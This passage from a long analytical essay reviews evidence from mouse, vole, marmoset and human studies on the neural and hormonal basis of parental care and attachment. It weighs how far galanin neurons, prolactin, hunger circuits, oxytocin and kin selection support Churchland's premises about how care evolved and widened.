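*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) first showed how much parenting depends on these cells. The team, working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, tracked *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on after firing. Parenting and mating both activated the MPOA, but when a male did one and then the other, only 20–30% of the active cells were the same, compared with about 70% when he did the same thing twice. Galanin was the best marker the team found for the cells active during parenting, although fewer than half of those cells contained it.

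The researchers then gave the galanin neurons a gene for a toxin, which killed about 60% of them on average. Virgin females that lost more than half of these neurons largely stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Among fathers with losses that large, 14% looked after pups, compared with 75% of those with intact neurons. Most mothers failed to retrieve their young. Killing a similar share of another type of MPOA neuron did not affect males' parenting, so general damage to the region cannot explain the result.

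In the reverse experiment, light switched on a virgin male's galanin neurons whenever he touched a pup with his snout. The males attacked in only 2 of 18 trials, compared with 18 of 19 trials without the light, and they groomed the pups at length. Virgin males therefore have a circuit for care that is normally inactive. The vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell that detects chemical signals from pups, helps keep it inactive. When males were bred without a protein that this organ needs, they attacked far less often, and many looked after the pups.

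Even so, the galanin neurons do not simply turn parental care on and off. The light made males groom pups but produced no other kind of care, and fathers who groomed more under the light spent less time crouching over the young. Only about a quarter of the neurons were active while females cared for pups. Killing the neurons also made males slower to mate, so some probably have functions other than parental care.

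Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, explained some of this by tracing the neurons' connections. In Scientific American's *A Command Center in the Mammalian Brain Orchestrates Parenting Behaviors*, Kohl says they number about 6,000 of the roughly 100 million neurons in a mouse's brain. They receive signals from more than 20 brain areas and send fibres to about 20, with a largely separate group of neurons connecting to each.

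Fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps carry out instinctive actions, control grooming. Activating them made both sexes groom pups more and stopped virgin males from attacking them. Silencing these fibres in virgin females reduced grooming. Activating the fibres to the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, hardly changed how mice treated pups, but it made males less aggressive towards other males. This may help keep a parent from being distracted by other adults.

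The fibres to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), one of the brain's main sources of dopamine, affect how hard a mouse will work to reach pups. When researchers put a barrier between mice and pups, activating these fibres made both males and females climb over it more often, and silencing them made virgin females do so less. But activating the fibres did not change how the mice treated the pups once they reached them, and virgin males still attacked. Wanting to reach a pup is therefore separable from being disposed to look after it, and care requires both.

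Kohl and colleagues recorded no significant change in the activity of the galanin neurons that project to the VTA while mice cared for pups, which left a gap in this account. Research on prolactin has since helped to fill it. Prolactin is best known for stimulating milk production, but deleting its receptor from the MPOA abolishes maternal care in mice without stopping lactation. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (Stagkourakis et al., 2020) found that prolactin directly excites galanin neurons, at least in males, where 11 of the 13 cells tested responded.

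Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, studied MPOA neurons that respond to prolactin and project to the VTA. These neurons became active when mice interacted with pups. Activating them released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, and made virgin females interact with pups more. Inhibiting them blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause. When the team removed prolactin's action from this pathway, new mothers did not show the usual increase in contact with their pups. The galanin neurons recorded in 2018 did not respond clearly, perhaps because they are partly different cells from these prolactin-sensitive ones.

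Dopamine motivates rodents to work for pups much as it motivates them to work for food. Mother rats will press a lever to get pups, and Jamieson and Kohl note that they can press more often for pups than for cocaine. The reward system also helps mice learn to care for pups. In virgin females learning to retrieve pups, dopamine neurons fire most when the mouse touches a pup, and inhibiting them at that moment makes her worse at retrieving later.

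### Marmosets and people

Common marmosets, small South American monkeys, usually have twins, which the mother, father and older siblings take turns carrying. In *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022) found that by the fourth week the twins together weigh about 30% as much as a parent, and that a marmoset carrying even one infant moves, eats, plays and grooms less. Caring for infants activated a group of MPOA neurons that also takes part in parenting in mice. When the researchers destroyed the part of the MPOA that contains these neurons, the animals carried infants less and were less tolerant of having them on their backs. Their general health and other behaviour did not change.

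This finding extends the causal evidence to a primate, although the animals that lost tolerance were helpers, not parents. It also shows that the MPOA supports tolerance when care is tedious. A mouse retrieves a pup in seconds, whereas a marmoset must tolerate a heavy, clinging infant for much longer.

The human evidence is weaker. Infants' faces and cries activate reward regions in mothers' brains, including the VTA, often more strongly when the infant is their own. In one study that Jamieson and Kohl cite, changes in progesterone and oestradiol late in pregnancy predicted how sensitively women treated their children a year after birth. These findings are correlations, and brain scanners cannot distinguish cell types within the MPOA. In AZoLifeSciences' *Study Identifies a Brain Pathway That Drives Maternal Reward and Bonding* (2026), a researcher named Perkinson hopes the prolactin work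 will reduce stigma for parents who struggle to bond, by attributing the difficulty to a brain pathway that has not switched on. This is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but the direct evidence for it so far comes from mice.

### How the same brain comes to attack

Natural selection has favoured other responses to infants besides care. Males of some species kill unfamiliar infants to gain a reproductive advantage, as Autry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*. Females of many species neglect or kill their own young when food is short or predators are common. A mother who abandons a litter she cannot feed may survive to raise another.

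In mice, one of the main groups of neurons that suppress care is in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a region that receives signals about smell and connects closely with the hypothalamus. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that Mei and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in females that did not normally attack pups. This triggered infanticide and suppressed mothering in lactating females. Mothering returned to normal when the light was turned off. Dayu Lin, who worked on the study, cautions in a statement from NYU Langone that nobody yet knows whether the two regions play the same roles in humans.

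The BNST neurons and a corresponding group in the MPOA inhibit each other. When one group is slightly more active, it suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition. A fairly small change in hormones or experience could therefore switch a mouse from attacking pups to caring for them, with little intermediate behaviour.

Several other signals affect the balance between care and neglect or aggression. The urocortin-3 neurons that Autry and colleagues studied receive input from stress neurons and promote neglect and mild aggression. In *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that serotonin neurons projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while a separate set projecting to the BNST suppresses contact with pups in virgins. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*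 reports that, with no pup present, activating a group of neurons in a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus raised the share of active care neurons in mothers from 7.7% to 48.1%.

Male mice shift from attacking pups to caring for them over the weeks after mating. Wu and colleagues kept males with their mates and tested the males with pups at different times after mating. Up to day 12, the males attacked the pups. At 17 to 20 days, just before the females gave birth, none attacked and half were paternal. By 25 to 27 days, all were paternal. The test pups were not their own, so the males had not just learned to recognise their offspring. Parenthood also seems to suppress attack through a mechanism separate from the one that produces care, because mothers and fathers that lost most of their galanin neurons stopped caring for pups but did not attack them.

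Churchland rejects the view that people are selfish by temperament. These experiments give her some support, since even virgin male mice that kill pups have the circuit for looking after them. But the experiments do not show that mammals are caring by temperament, because how a mouse treats pups depends on its sex, hormones and experience, and on how recently it has eaten.

### Hunger against care

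*Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari et al., 2025), a study from Kohl's laboratory, reports that about 60% of virgin female mice that had never met a pup attacked pups after a few hours without food. Hunger did not make the mice more likely to attack adult intruders or prey, and feeding them again reduced the attacks on pups.

Hunger can make female mice attack pups through a set of neurons in the arcuate nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that controls feeding. These neurons drive a mouse to eat when she is short of energy. Activating them made well-fed females attack pups, and inhibiting them in hungry females prevented most attacks. After researchers stimulated only the fibres from these neurons to the MPOA for 30 minutes, all five well-fed mice attacked. Stimulating the fibres to two nearby areas did not have this effect.

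In the MPOA, the hunger neurons release NPY, which inhibits channels in the cell membrane that keep the MPOA neurons ready to fire. The neurons have fewer of these channels when the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol is high, so NPY can silence them then, but they stay active when the ratio is low. The ratio changes over the mouse's reproductive cycle of four to five days. Hungry females accordingly attacked least often in oestrus (32%) and most often in the next stage, metestrus (70%).

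Two further tests support this explanation. The team first removed the oestrogen receptor from the MPOA, which should make the neurons behave as if the ratio were high. Every female then attacked pups when hungry, compared with a predicted 40% of normal mice. Removing the progesterone receptor had the opposite effect, with 23% attacking compared with a predicted 53%. The team also infused the MPOA of well-fed females with a drug that blocks the channels. These females attacked pups but ate no more than usual.

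When a hungry mouse attacks a pup, she does not seem to see it as food. Hunger neurons normally become less active as soon as a mouse detects food, but they became more active when a mouse investigated a pup. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to protect the pups and could not see whether the mouse would have eaten one.

Caring for pups can also suppress self-care. The presence of pups can reduce how much a hungry mouse eats, and activating some MPOA neurons is enough to inhibit feeding. The arcuate nucleus is the second-largest source of signals to the galanin neurons, and Kohl and colleagues found that those neurons become less active when a mother eats. She cannot eat and groom a pup at the same time.

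### Care against danger

Mice dislike water. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put three pups on the far side of a shallow pool and tested ten mothers and ten virgin females. The pool was empty at first, then 3 mm deep, then 20 mm deep. The virgins were not related to the pups, but they had shared a cage with the mothers since early in the pregnancy. With no pups across the pool, the mice became more reluctant to enter as the water rose. With pups there, they crossed sooner and more often. The researchers describe the result as a subtraction:

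*net motivation = motivation for pups − perceived adversity*

Unexpectedly, the virgin mice did better than the mothers as the water got deeper, even though the mothers were more skilled at handling pups. The mothers had been warier of the pool even with no pups behind it, so they may have wanted the pups just as much but minded the water more. The virgins' advantage was fairly modest. In the deepest water, six virgins and five mothers brought pups back, although the virgins were quicker and generally got further through the sequence from sniffing a pup to settling it in the nest. Every mouse faced the three depths in the same order on the same day, so the virgins may simply have improved with practice.

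In a harder version, trained virgin mice had to cross the water and open a tube to free trapped pups. Every mouse that opened the tubes also retrieved pups, which suggests that these mice wanted to reach the pups and were not just curious about the tubes. The team also compared the brains of rescuers and non-rescuers, but groups of four and three mice are too small to establish which regions explain the difference in behavior.

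Experience with pups probably explains much of why care gave way to hunger in one experiment but withstood the danger of water in the other. The virgins that attacked when hungry had never met a pup, whereas those that crossed the water had lived with a litter. Jamieson and Kohl report that hunger does not make virgin females attack if they have already had repeated contact with pups. To separate the effect of experience from that of the kind of threat, researchers could test hungry females at the pool, some with experience of pups and some without.

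### Connected circuits and common descent

According to premise 2, parental care is a modification of self-regulation, and in living mice the two are closely connected. The preoptic area helps control temperature and also contains galanin neurons involved in sleep, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*. Motherhood also changes how a mouse looks after herself. In *Mesolimbic dopamine signaling mediates increased hedonic feeding and food seeking*, Pattnaik, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that lactating mice release more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during feeding tasks and work harder for food. Blocking dopamine receptors reduced their food seeking to the level of non-lactating mice.

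But these connections would be useful whatever the origin of care. A mother uses the same body to feed herself, keep warm, escape danger and tend her pups, so any circuit for care must receive information about her other needs. The effect of hunger on care in mice is therefore as consistent with separate origins and a later connection as it is with a common origin.

Neurons that serve both self-care and care for offspring would be better evidence for co-option. The most promising candidates are MPOA neurons with an oestrogen receptor, which contribute to parenting, mating and torpor, a state in which a mouse saves energy by letting its body temperature fall. But this broad group may contain different cells for each function, just as Wu and colleagues found largely different cells for parenting and mating. Recording from individual neurons while a mouse cools down, eats and looks after pups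 would show how much the functions overlap, but only comparisons between species could show which function came first.

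## How much oxytocin and vasopressin explain

Progesterone, prolactin, dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y all change how a mouse treats pups, but Premise 3 is that oxytocin and vasopressin explain much of how self-care extends to others. Churchland has not always put it so strongly, and in 2015 described caring as "supported by the neuroendocrine system", a phrase that covers every hormone the brain controls or responds to.

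The claim that oxytocin explains much of attachment can mean three things. If oxytocin is sufficient, giving it to an animal should create a bond that would not otherwise have formed. If it is necessary, no bond should form without it. If it is one modulator among several, bonds depend on a number of systems, and oxytocin changes how quickly they form, with whom, how strong they are or how well they survive stress. The same distinctions apply to vasopressin, and to care for young as well as to attachment. Modulation is the easiest claim to support because almost any effect of the peptide counts as evidence for it, but it is informative only when researchers can say what the peptide changes.

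### How prairie voles made oxytocin famous

Prairie voles are among the about 9% of mammals that live in lasting pairs (Blumenthal and Young, 2023, *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives*). Biologists using live traps caught prairie vole mates together more often than chance would predict, but caught meadow voles, close relatives that do not form pairs, alone. Researchers measure the bond with the partner preference test. They tether a vole's mate at one end of an apparatus and a stranger of the mate's sex at the other, then let the vole move freely between them for three hours. Bonded voles huddle mostly with their mates and often attack the strangers. The test does not measure distress at separation, which is also part of attachment.

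Larry Young described a difference in oxytocin receptors between prairie voles, which form pairs, and montane voles, which do not. This difference extends beyond the nucleus accumbens. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors in the BNST and in part of the prefrontal cortex, while those of montane voles are concentrated in regions that control innate sexual behaviour. But the two species differ in many other ways, so to find out whether the peptides cause bonding, researchers had to change their action in living voles.

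When researchers infused oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles without ovaries, the females came to prefer a partner to a stranger. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this, as *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor, V1a, before mating prevented both the preference for the partner and the aggression towards strangers. When other researchers gave females extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, the females were more affectionate towards their partners and looked after unfamiliar pups more. Reducing the receptors there disrupted pair bonding.

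The infusions show that oxytocin is sufficient for bonding only in a restricted sense. It can trigger a bond in a prairie vole, whose brain already has receptors in the right places and everything else that bonding requires. The infusions don't show that oxytocin would make a solitary species form pair bonds. The blocking drugs seemed to show that prairie voles cannot bond without oxytocin, and this was the standard view for about thirty years.

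### Bonding without the receptor

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested that view by disabling the gene for the receptor. They injected the gene-editing tool CRISPR into single-cell embryos and bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation. Using a radioactive molecule that sticks to oxytocin receptors, they detected none in the brains of voles with two mutated copies of the gene. They then housed these voles with normal animals of the opposite sex for a week and gave them the partner preference test.

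Males and females of all three lines huddled with their partners much as normal voles did. Most also rejected strangers, although in one line the males were not significantly more aggressive to strangers than to their partners. Three laboratories did the work, using two designs of apparatus, so a fault in one colony or one test is unlikely to explain the result.

The team watched parents from two of the lines during their pups' first three days. Mothers and fathers without the receptor spent as much time in contact with their young as normal parents did, and the mothers nursed them. However, in one line significantly fewer of their litters survived to weaning, and in both lines the surviving litters were smaller. The pups were also lighter, probably because their mothers released less milk. Six mothers, all without the receptor, dropped out of the observations because they or their mates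 had died, so the mothers without it that remained may have been the healthier ones.

Mice depend on the oxytocin receptor for milk even more than voles do. A mouse without the receptor cannot release milk, and all her pups die within a day of birth. So a mother can need oxytocin to feed her young even if she doesn't need it to develop the disposition to care for them. Churchland's premise is about that disposition, and the vole experiment is strong evidence that it can develop without the receptor.

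Oxytocin still affects how voles bond. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, used one of the same vole lines and recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as the animals met, mated and chose between partners and strangers. They tested females after six hours, by which time normal females have formed a preference, and males after five days, because males bond more slowly. All ten females without the receptor preferred their partners, as did all eight normal females. All ten normal males also preferred their partners, but of the nine males without the receptor, five strongly preferred their partners and three strongly preferred the stranger.

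The mutation also had opposite effects on the sexes at their first meeting. Females without the receptor showed less interest than normal females in an unfamiliar male, whereas males without it showed more interest than normal males in an unfamiliar female and never struck her. So oxytocin does not simply make voles more sociable. Long and colleagues suggest that it encourages females to accept a mate and makes males less promiscuous. In males without the receptor, activity in the nucleus accumbens during the first half hour with a female predicted whether they would prefer her five days later, though this correlation comes from only six animals.

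### Friends and strangers

Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of their own sex. Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and their colleagues studied these friendships in voles without the oxytocin receptor and published the results in August 2025. Robert Sanders reports in a University of California article that normal voles prefer a companion to a stranger after about a day together. Voles without the receptor showed no preference after a day and took up to a week to develop one.

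The researchers next put voles that had lived together for a long time into a group enclosure with many rooms connected by tubes. Normal voles at first stayed near the animals they knew, but those without the receptor mixed with strangers straight away. In another test, females pressed a lever to reach another vole. Normal females pressed more for a mate or a friend than for a stranger. Females without the receptor still pressed more for a mate, but not for a friend.

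Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. This fits the results from the group enclosure well. But the abstract of *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the mutant voles also found company in general less rewarding, so they probably lost more than selectivity.

The mutation's effects on how voles respond to strangers are also inconsistent. In the friendship study, voles without the receptor were less wary of strangers and less aggressive to them, whereas Long and colleagues found that females without the receptor avoided unfamiliar males. Long and colleagues propose that oxytocin speeds up bonding, which fits the friendship results and earlier findings that mutant voles took about twice as long to bond with a mate. It fits less well with the females in their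 own study, which preferred their partners as early as normal females do. The effect of oxytocin on bonding seems to depend on the vole's sex, the kind of relationship and which stranger the vole is tested with.

Evidence from other species suggests that oxytocin helps animals tell individuals apart. Mice that cannot make oxytocin fail to recognise littermates after repeated meetings, and giving them oxytocin corrects this, according to *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress*. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within 30 minutes of giving birth and then rejects other lambs. Blumenthal and Young report that oxytocin in her olfactory bulb helps her tell her lamb from others by increasing the release of several other signalling molecules.

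A mother mouse needs this ability less because she will nurse any pup she finds in the nest. An animal can therefore care for young without being attached to a particular individual, and oxytocin may matter more for attachment. Churchland's account depends on both care and attachment, since it begins with mothers and ends with people who care about particular friends, but there is no reason to expect oxytocin to contribute equally to each.

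### Pup calls and stress

In mice, oxytocin helps females notice pups in need. Marlin and colleagues (2015) studied this effect in the auditory cortex, which analyses sound. Blumenthal and Young explain that oxytocin alters the balance there between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. Pup calls then stand out from background noise, and the female becomes more likely to fetch the pup. Oxytocin modulates retrieval in a fairly exact sense, because it makes the call easier to detect while other parts of the brain, including the MPOA, produce the behaviour.

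Mice can also care for pups without oxytocin signalling, provided that conditions are calm. Tsuneoka, Yoshihara and colleagues (2022) tested two groups of mutant mice in *Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice*. The first group had mutations in the genes for the oxytocin receptor and two vasopressin receptors, V1a and V1b. The second could not make oxytocin and had mutations in the genes for the same two vasopressin receptors and for another hormone that some MPOA neurons produce. Mothers in both groups could not release milk, but otherwise mothers, fathers and virgins of both sexes treated pups almost exactly as their littermates did.

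When the researchers stressed virgin females by restraining them and then immediately gave them pups, however, the females without the oxytocin receptor retrieved fewer pups than the others. They had a normal hormonal response to restraint and behaved normally in standard anxiety tests, so they were apparently no more stressed than the others, but stress seems to have interfered more with their care. Removing the V1b receptor lowers a mouse's response to stress, and removing it along with the oxytocin receptor restored retrieval.

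Oxytocin may protect bonding in a similar way. Blumenthal and Young describe an experiment in which researchers separated female prairie voles from their parents and littermates for three hours a day during the first two weeks of life. As adults, many of these females could not form pair bonds, but those with the most oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens bonded normally. The link between receptors and bonding is only a correlation, and the females with more receptors may have differed in other ways too. Still, it suggests that experiments on well-fed, undisturbed animals underestimate what oxytocin contributes in the wild, where most mothers face disturbances while raising their young.

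The evidence on vasopressin is less consistent. In female rats, increasing the number of V1a receptors in the MPOA improves maternal care, and blocking them impairs it. In male prairie voles, vasopressin affects paternal care through the same receptor in another region, the lateral septum. Yet mice with mutations in two vasopressin receptors look after pups normally. The mice could differ because they are another species, or because removing a receptor for life has different effects from blocking it for an hour.

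### Whether other systems take over

That last possibility is the main reply to the knockout experiments. A vole that has never had an oxytocin receptor develops without one, and its brain may come to rely on something else. What it can do without the receptor therefore does not show that ordinary voles make no use of theirs. In The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, the neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson, who did not work on the friendship study, says that when a gene has been missing from every cell since birth, researchers cannot tell how far the brain has compensated.

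Milder changes to the receptor sometimes have larger effects, as this reply predicts. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* reports that reducing the receptor by up to 40% in any of three brain regions made female prairie voles avoid other voles. A larger effect from losing some receptors than from losing them all would be hard to explain unless the brain adjusts to a lifelong loss. But the comparison is inexact, because avoiding other voles in general differs from failing to prefer a partner.

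Vasopressin is the obvious substitute for oxytocin, since each peptide can act on the other's receptors. So far, researchers have found little sign of this substitution in voles. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in either peptide, and no change in V1a receptors in the few animals they checked. Black, Beery and colleagues measured oxytocin in brain tissue and found that voles without the oxytocin receptor released less of it in the nucleus accumbens, from fewer sites. However, Devanand Manoli, who led the 2023 study, says the remaining oxytocin could still act through vasopressin receptors.

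In their study of parental care in mice, Tsuneoka and colleagues can rule out that oxytocin was still acting, because some of the mice made none. They cannot completely rule out that vasopressin took over, because one of the V1a mutations they used did not fully disable the receptor.

Another, simpler explanation for the different results of the drug and mutation experiments is that the drugs may act on more than the oxytocin receptor. If a blocking drug also interfered with another receptor that bonding requires, the older experiments would have overstated oxytocin's importance. Researchers could decide between this explanation and compensation by deleting the oxytocin receptor in adult voles, one brain region at a time. If bonding failed, compensation would better explain the knockout results.

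Compensation would support premise 3 less than it seems to. It would mean that oxytocin does a job that bonding requires in a normal vole, but that some other molecule or circuit can do the same job well enough for most of these voles to bond and raise young. Oxytocin would then be the usual but not the only means of producing attachment.

### Nasal sprays and blood tests in people

Researchers cannot delete a gene from human volunteers or infuse oxytocin into their brains, so most give it as a nasal spray. In a typical trial, participants receive 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo, wait 45 minutes and then perform a task, such as deciding how much money to entrust to a stranger. The best-known claim from these trials is that oxytocin makes people more trusting.

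The reported effects of oxytocin are modest. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* (Marsh, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 0.21 for recognising faces to 0.43 for trust in members of one's own group. These figures are the difference between the average scores of the oxytocin and placebo groups, divided by how much individual scores typically vary. With an effect of 0.43, a randomly chosen person given oxytocin spray would score higher than a randomly chosen person given the placebo about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the spray had no effect. A trial needs about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, and about 360 in each group for an effect of 0.21. Small trials will often miss effects like these, and those that find one will tend to exaggerate it.

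The direction of the effect also varies. Marsh and colleagues describe research in which oxytocin increased trust only among people who were not very trusting to begin with, and donations only among those whose parents had seldom withdrawn affection as punishment. In people with borderline personality disorder, oxytocin reduced trust and cooperation. In other trials, it increased envy and gloating, or led people to favour their own group.

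Some of these differences may be real, since oxytocin also has opposite effects on male and female voles. But dividing participants by personality or upbringing gives researchers many subgroups to test, and an effect may appear in one of them by chance. Marsh and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state in advance which effects they will test, and that independent teams repeat the experiments. The evidence they review does not establish that oxytocin makes people in general more trusting.

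It is also unclear how much of the spray reaches the brain. In an experiment on six macaques, researchers used oxytocin labelled to distinguish it from the animals' own. After a nasal dose, it appeared in brain regions along the nerves from the nose and face, in concentrations high enough to activate the receptor. It did not reach those regions when injected into a vein. This is good evidence that some oxytocin from a nasal dose can reach the brain, but the amounts may vary a lot, and the researchers examined the brains long after much of the dose would have broken down.

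A larger dose of oxytocin spray is not necessarily more effective. In men, 48 units increased the amygdala's response instead of reducing it, perhaps because the extra oxytocin also acted on vasopressin receptors. Researchers cannot yet map oxytocin receptors in a living human brain, so they do not know exactly where in the brain the oxytocin would need to go.

Other studies measure the oxytocin that people produce themselves, usually in blood, saliva or urine. For example, mothers with more oxytocin in their blood show more activity in the amygdala and nucleus accumbens when they look at their own infants. Researchers interpreting such a result have to assume that the level in the blood reflects the level in the brain. This assumption has some basis, because the neurons that release oxytocin into the blood during birth also have branches that release it in the brain. But very little oxytocin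 passes from the blood into the brain, and the pattern of release depends on what triggered it.

Oxytocin measurements can also be inaccurate. Many laboratories use immunoassays, which detect a molecule using an antibody that binds to it. If the antibody also binds to other molecules in the sample, the reading will be too high, and people may appear to differ in oxytocin when they actually differ in those molecules.

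Churchland helped raise these doubts. In 2012, she and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman published *Modulating Social Behavior with Oxytocin*, with a subtitle that begins "How does it work?" A year later, she, Michael McCullough and Armando Mendez published *Problems with Measuring Peripheral Oxytocin* (oxytocin outside the brain), with a subtitle about whether data on oxytocin and human behaviour can be trusted. Critics who dismiss her account because the human trials are weak are therefore attacking a stronger position than the one she took.

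### Care without a central molecule

Premise 3 can be defended in a more limited form, in which oxytocin and vasopressin help care begin, withstand stress, and become directed towards particular individuals. Oxytocin has the better evidence for each role, nearly all of it from rodents and sheep. This version is weaker than the claim that the two hormones do "much of the work", but it is more specific and easier to test.

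Premise 2 does not depend on the stronger version, because it is about where the circuits for care came from, not which molecules adjust them now.

Premise 4, the widening of care, is more open to doubt. Churchland's suggestion that small changes in the distribution of receptors might be enough cannot be right for the oxytocin receptor alone, since prairie voles without that receptor still form pairs. Vasopressin receptors might compensate, and Berendzen and colleagues propose testing voles that lack the vasopressin receptor V1a, or both V1a and the oxytocin receptor. If those voles also bonded, pair bonding would have to depend mainly on the brain's wiring or on other chemicals, such as dopamine.

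A modulator can still matter a great deal in evolution. Long and colleagues point out that mates become scarce when prairie voles are thinly spread. A vole that accepts a mate promptly and stays with it may then leave more offspring than one that bonds a few days later or leaves its mate for a stranger. Selection could therefore have favoured more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, even though a vole kept in a warm cage with a partner for a week can bond without them.

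Churchland's account does lose a convenient piece of evidence for co-option. The oxytocin family's older roles in regulating the body seemed to link self-care to care for others. If care can develop without oxytocin, the molecule's history doesn't show how care evolved, and the case for co-option has to rest on the neurons themselves.

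## From offspring to mates, kin and companions

When a female red squirrel nurses an orphan, her own litter does a little worse. Any gene that made an animal more generous to others would have reduced its reproductive success in a similar way. Premise 4 is the claim that small further changes widened care to mates, kin and companions, and a defence of it must include an explanation of how such genes could spread. It helps to establish when selection would favour them before asking how the brain changed.

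### When helping a relative pays

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. Selection favours costly help when

*rb > c*

Here *b* is the number of extra surviving offspring the recipient gains from the help, and *c* is the number the helper loses by giving it. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two animals share a given gene through recent common ancestry. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. A gene for helping can become more common even if the helper has fewer offspring, because the relatives it helps may carry the gene too.

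Red squirrels make a good test because they live alone on territories, so an adopting mother does not gain a larger group. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, found five adoptions among 2,230 litters followed in Yukon over 19 years. In one case, a mother with four young took in a fifth, and DNA tests put its relatedness to her at 0.368. The study's estimates imply that a squirrel in a litter of five has a chance of about 0.212 of surviving to the next spring, so *rb* was 0.368 × 0.212, or about 0.078. Adding the fifth pup lowered the survival chance of each of her own four by about 0.035. Since she shares half her genes with each of them, *c* was 4 × 0.035 × 0.5, or 0.070, slightly less than *rb*. With a relatedness of 0.125, *rb* would have been 0.027 and the adoption would have been a net loss.

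This example proves little because the adoption satisfies the rule only if relatedness was above about 0.33, and the DNA estimate exceeds that threshold by much less than its own error. In two other adoptions the benefit exceeded the cost by just 0.0002, and in the remaining two the mothers had already lost their litters, so the calculation set the cost at zero. The overall pattern is more convincing. When an orphaned litter had a related nursing female nearby, she adopted one of the young in five of seven cases, but when only unrelated nursing females were nearby, none adopted in any of 27 cases.

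Selection can also favour regular help for relatives. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that birds that helped raise other birds' broods had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the chicks. Helping lowered their own chance of survival, but the benefit to their relatives outweighed this loss. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, reviews similar evidence from other birds, mammals and social insects.

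Hamilton's rule is less informative in its most general form. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that this version covers all natural selection, including cases where *r* is zero, so biologists can reasonably disagree about what it explains. The evidence from squirrels and tits supports the narrower claim that animals can gain by helping family, so the widening of care to kin is the easiest part of premise 4 to explain.

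### Familiarity as a sign of kinship

A squirrel needs some cue that usually goes with relatedness to an orphan, but she does not need to know the relatedness itself. When researchers moved pups between nests, foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own, so mothers do not seem to favour their own young within a nest. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that a female judges an orphan by whether she knew its mother, although nobody had tested this.

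Recognising relatives by an inherited mark, such as a smell, tends to undermine itself, a problem known as Crozier's paradox. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2022) illustrates it with birds that help only birds of their own colour. If most are blue and a few are orange, a blue bird meets birds of its own colour more often and so receives more help. Blue birds then leave more offspring until orange disappears, and colour can no longer distinguish relatives from other birds.

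Their mathematical model also shows how this problem can be solved. If birds lose little by passing over mismatched partners and continuing to look, orange birds find one another. The rare colour is then the better sign of kinship, because two orange birds are unlikely to match by chance. This may explain why some animals, plants and microbes do recognise relatives genetically. Parasites may also keep the marks diverse, because rare types resist infection better, but this process is less simple than biologists had assumed. *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2023) found that parasites often make a mark fluctuate to high frequency.

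Many birds and mammals rely on familiarity instead. In *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats*, every female paired with an unfamiliar male had young, whether or not he was a relative, but no female paired with a familiar male did. That experiment concerns mating, but people seem to use a similar cue when deciding whom to help. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* concludes that growing up in the same home influences relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness does. It also describes rodents that treat relatives differently from non-relatives even when the animals grew up apart, so familiarity is not the only cue.

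Animals that care for whoever they grew up with will mostly care for kin in the wild, but they will also favour an unrelated animal raised alongside them. Care could therefore spread to some companions without any further genetic change, which is useful for Churchland's account. This is a version of the spillover that Churchland considered, but it starts from bonds with family rather than mates.

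### Rats that free trapped companions

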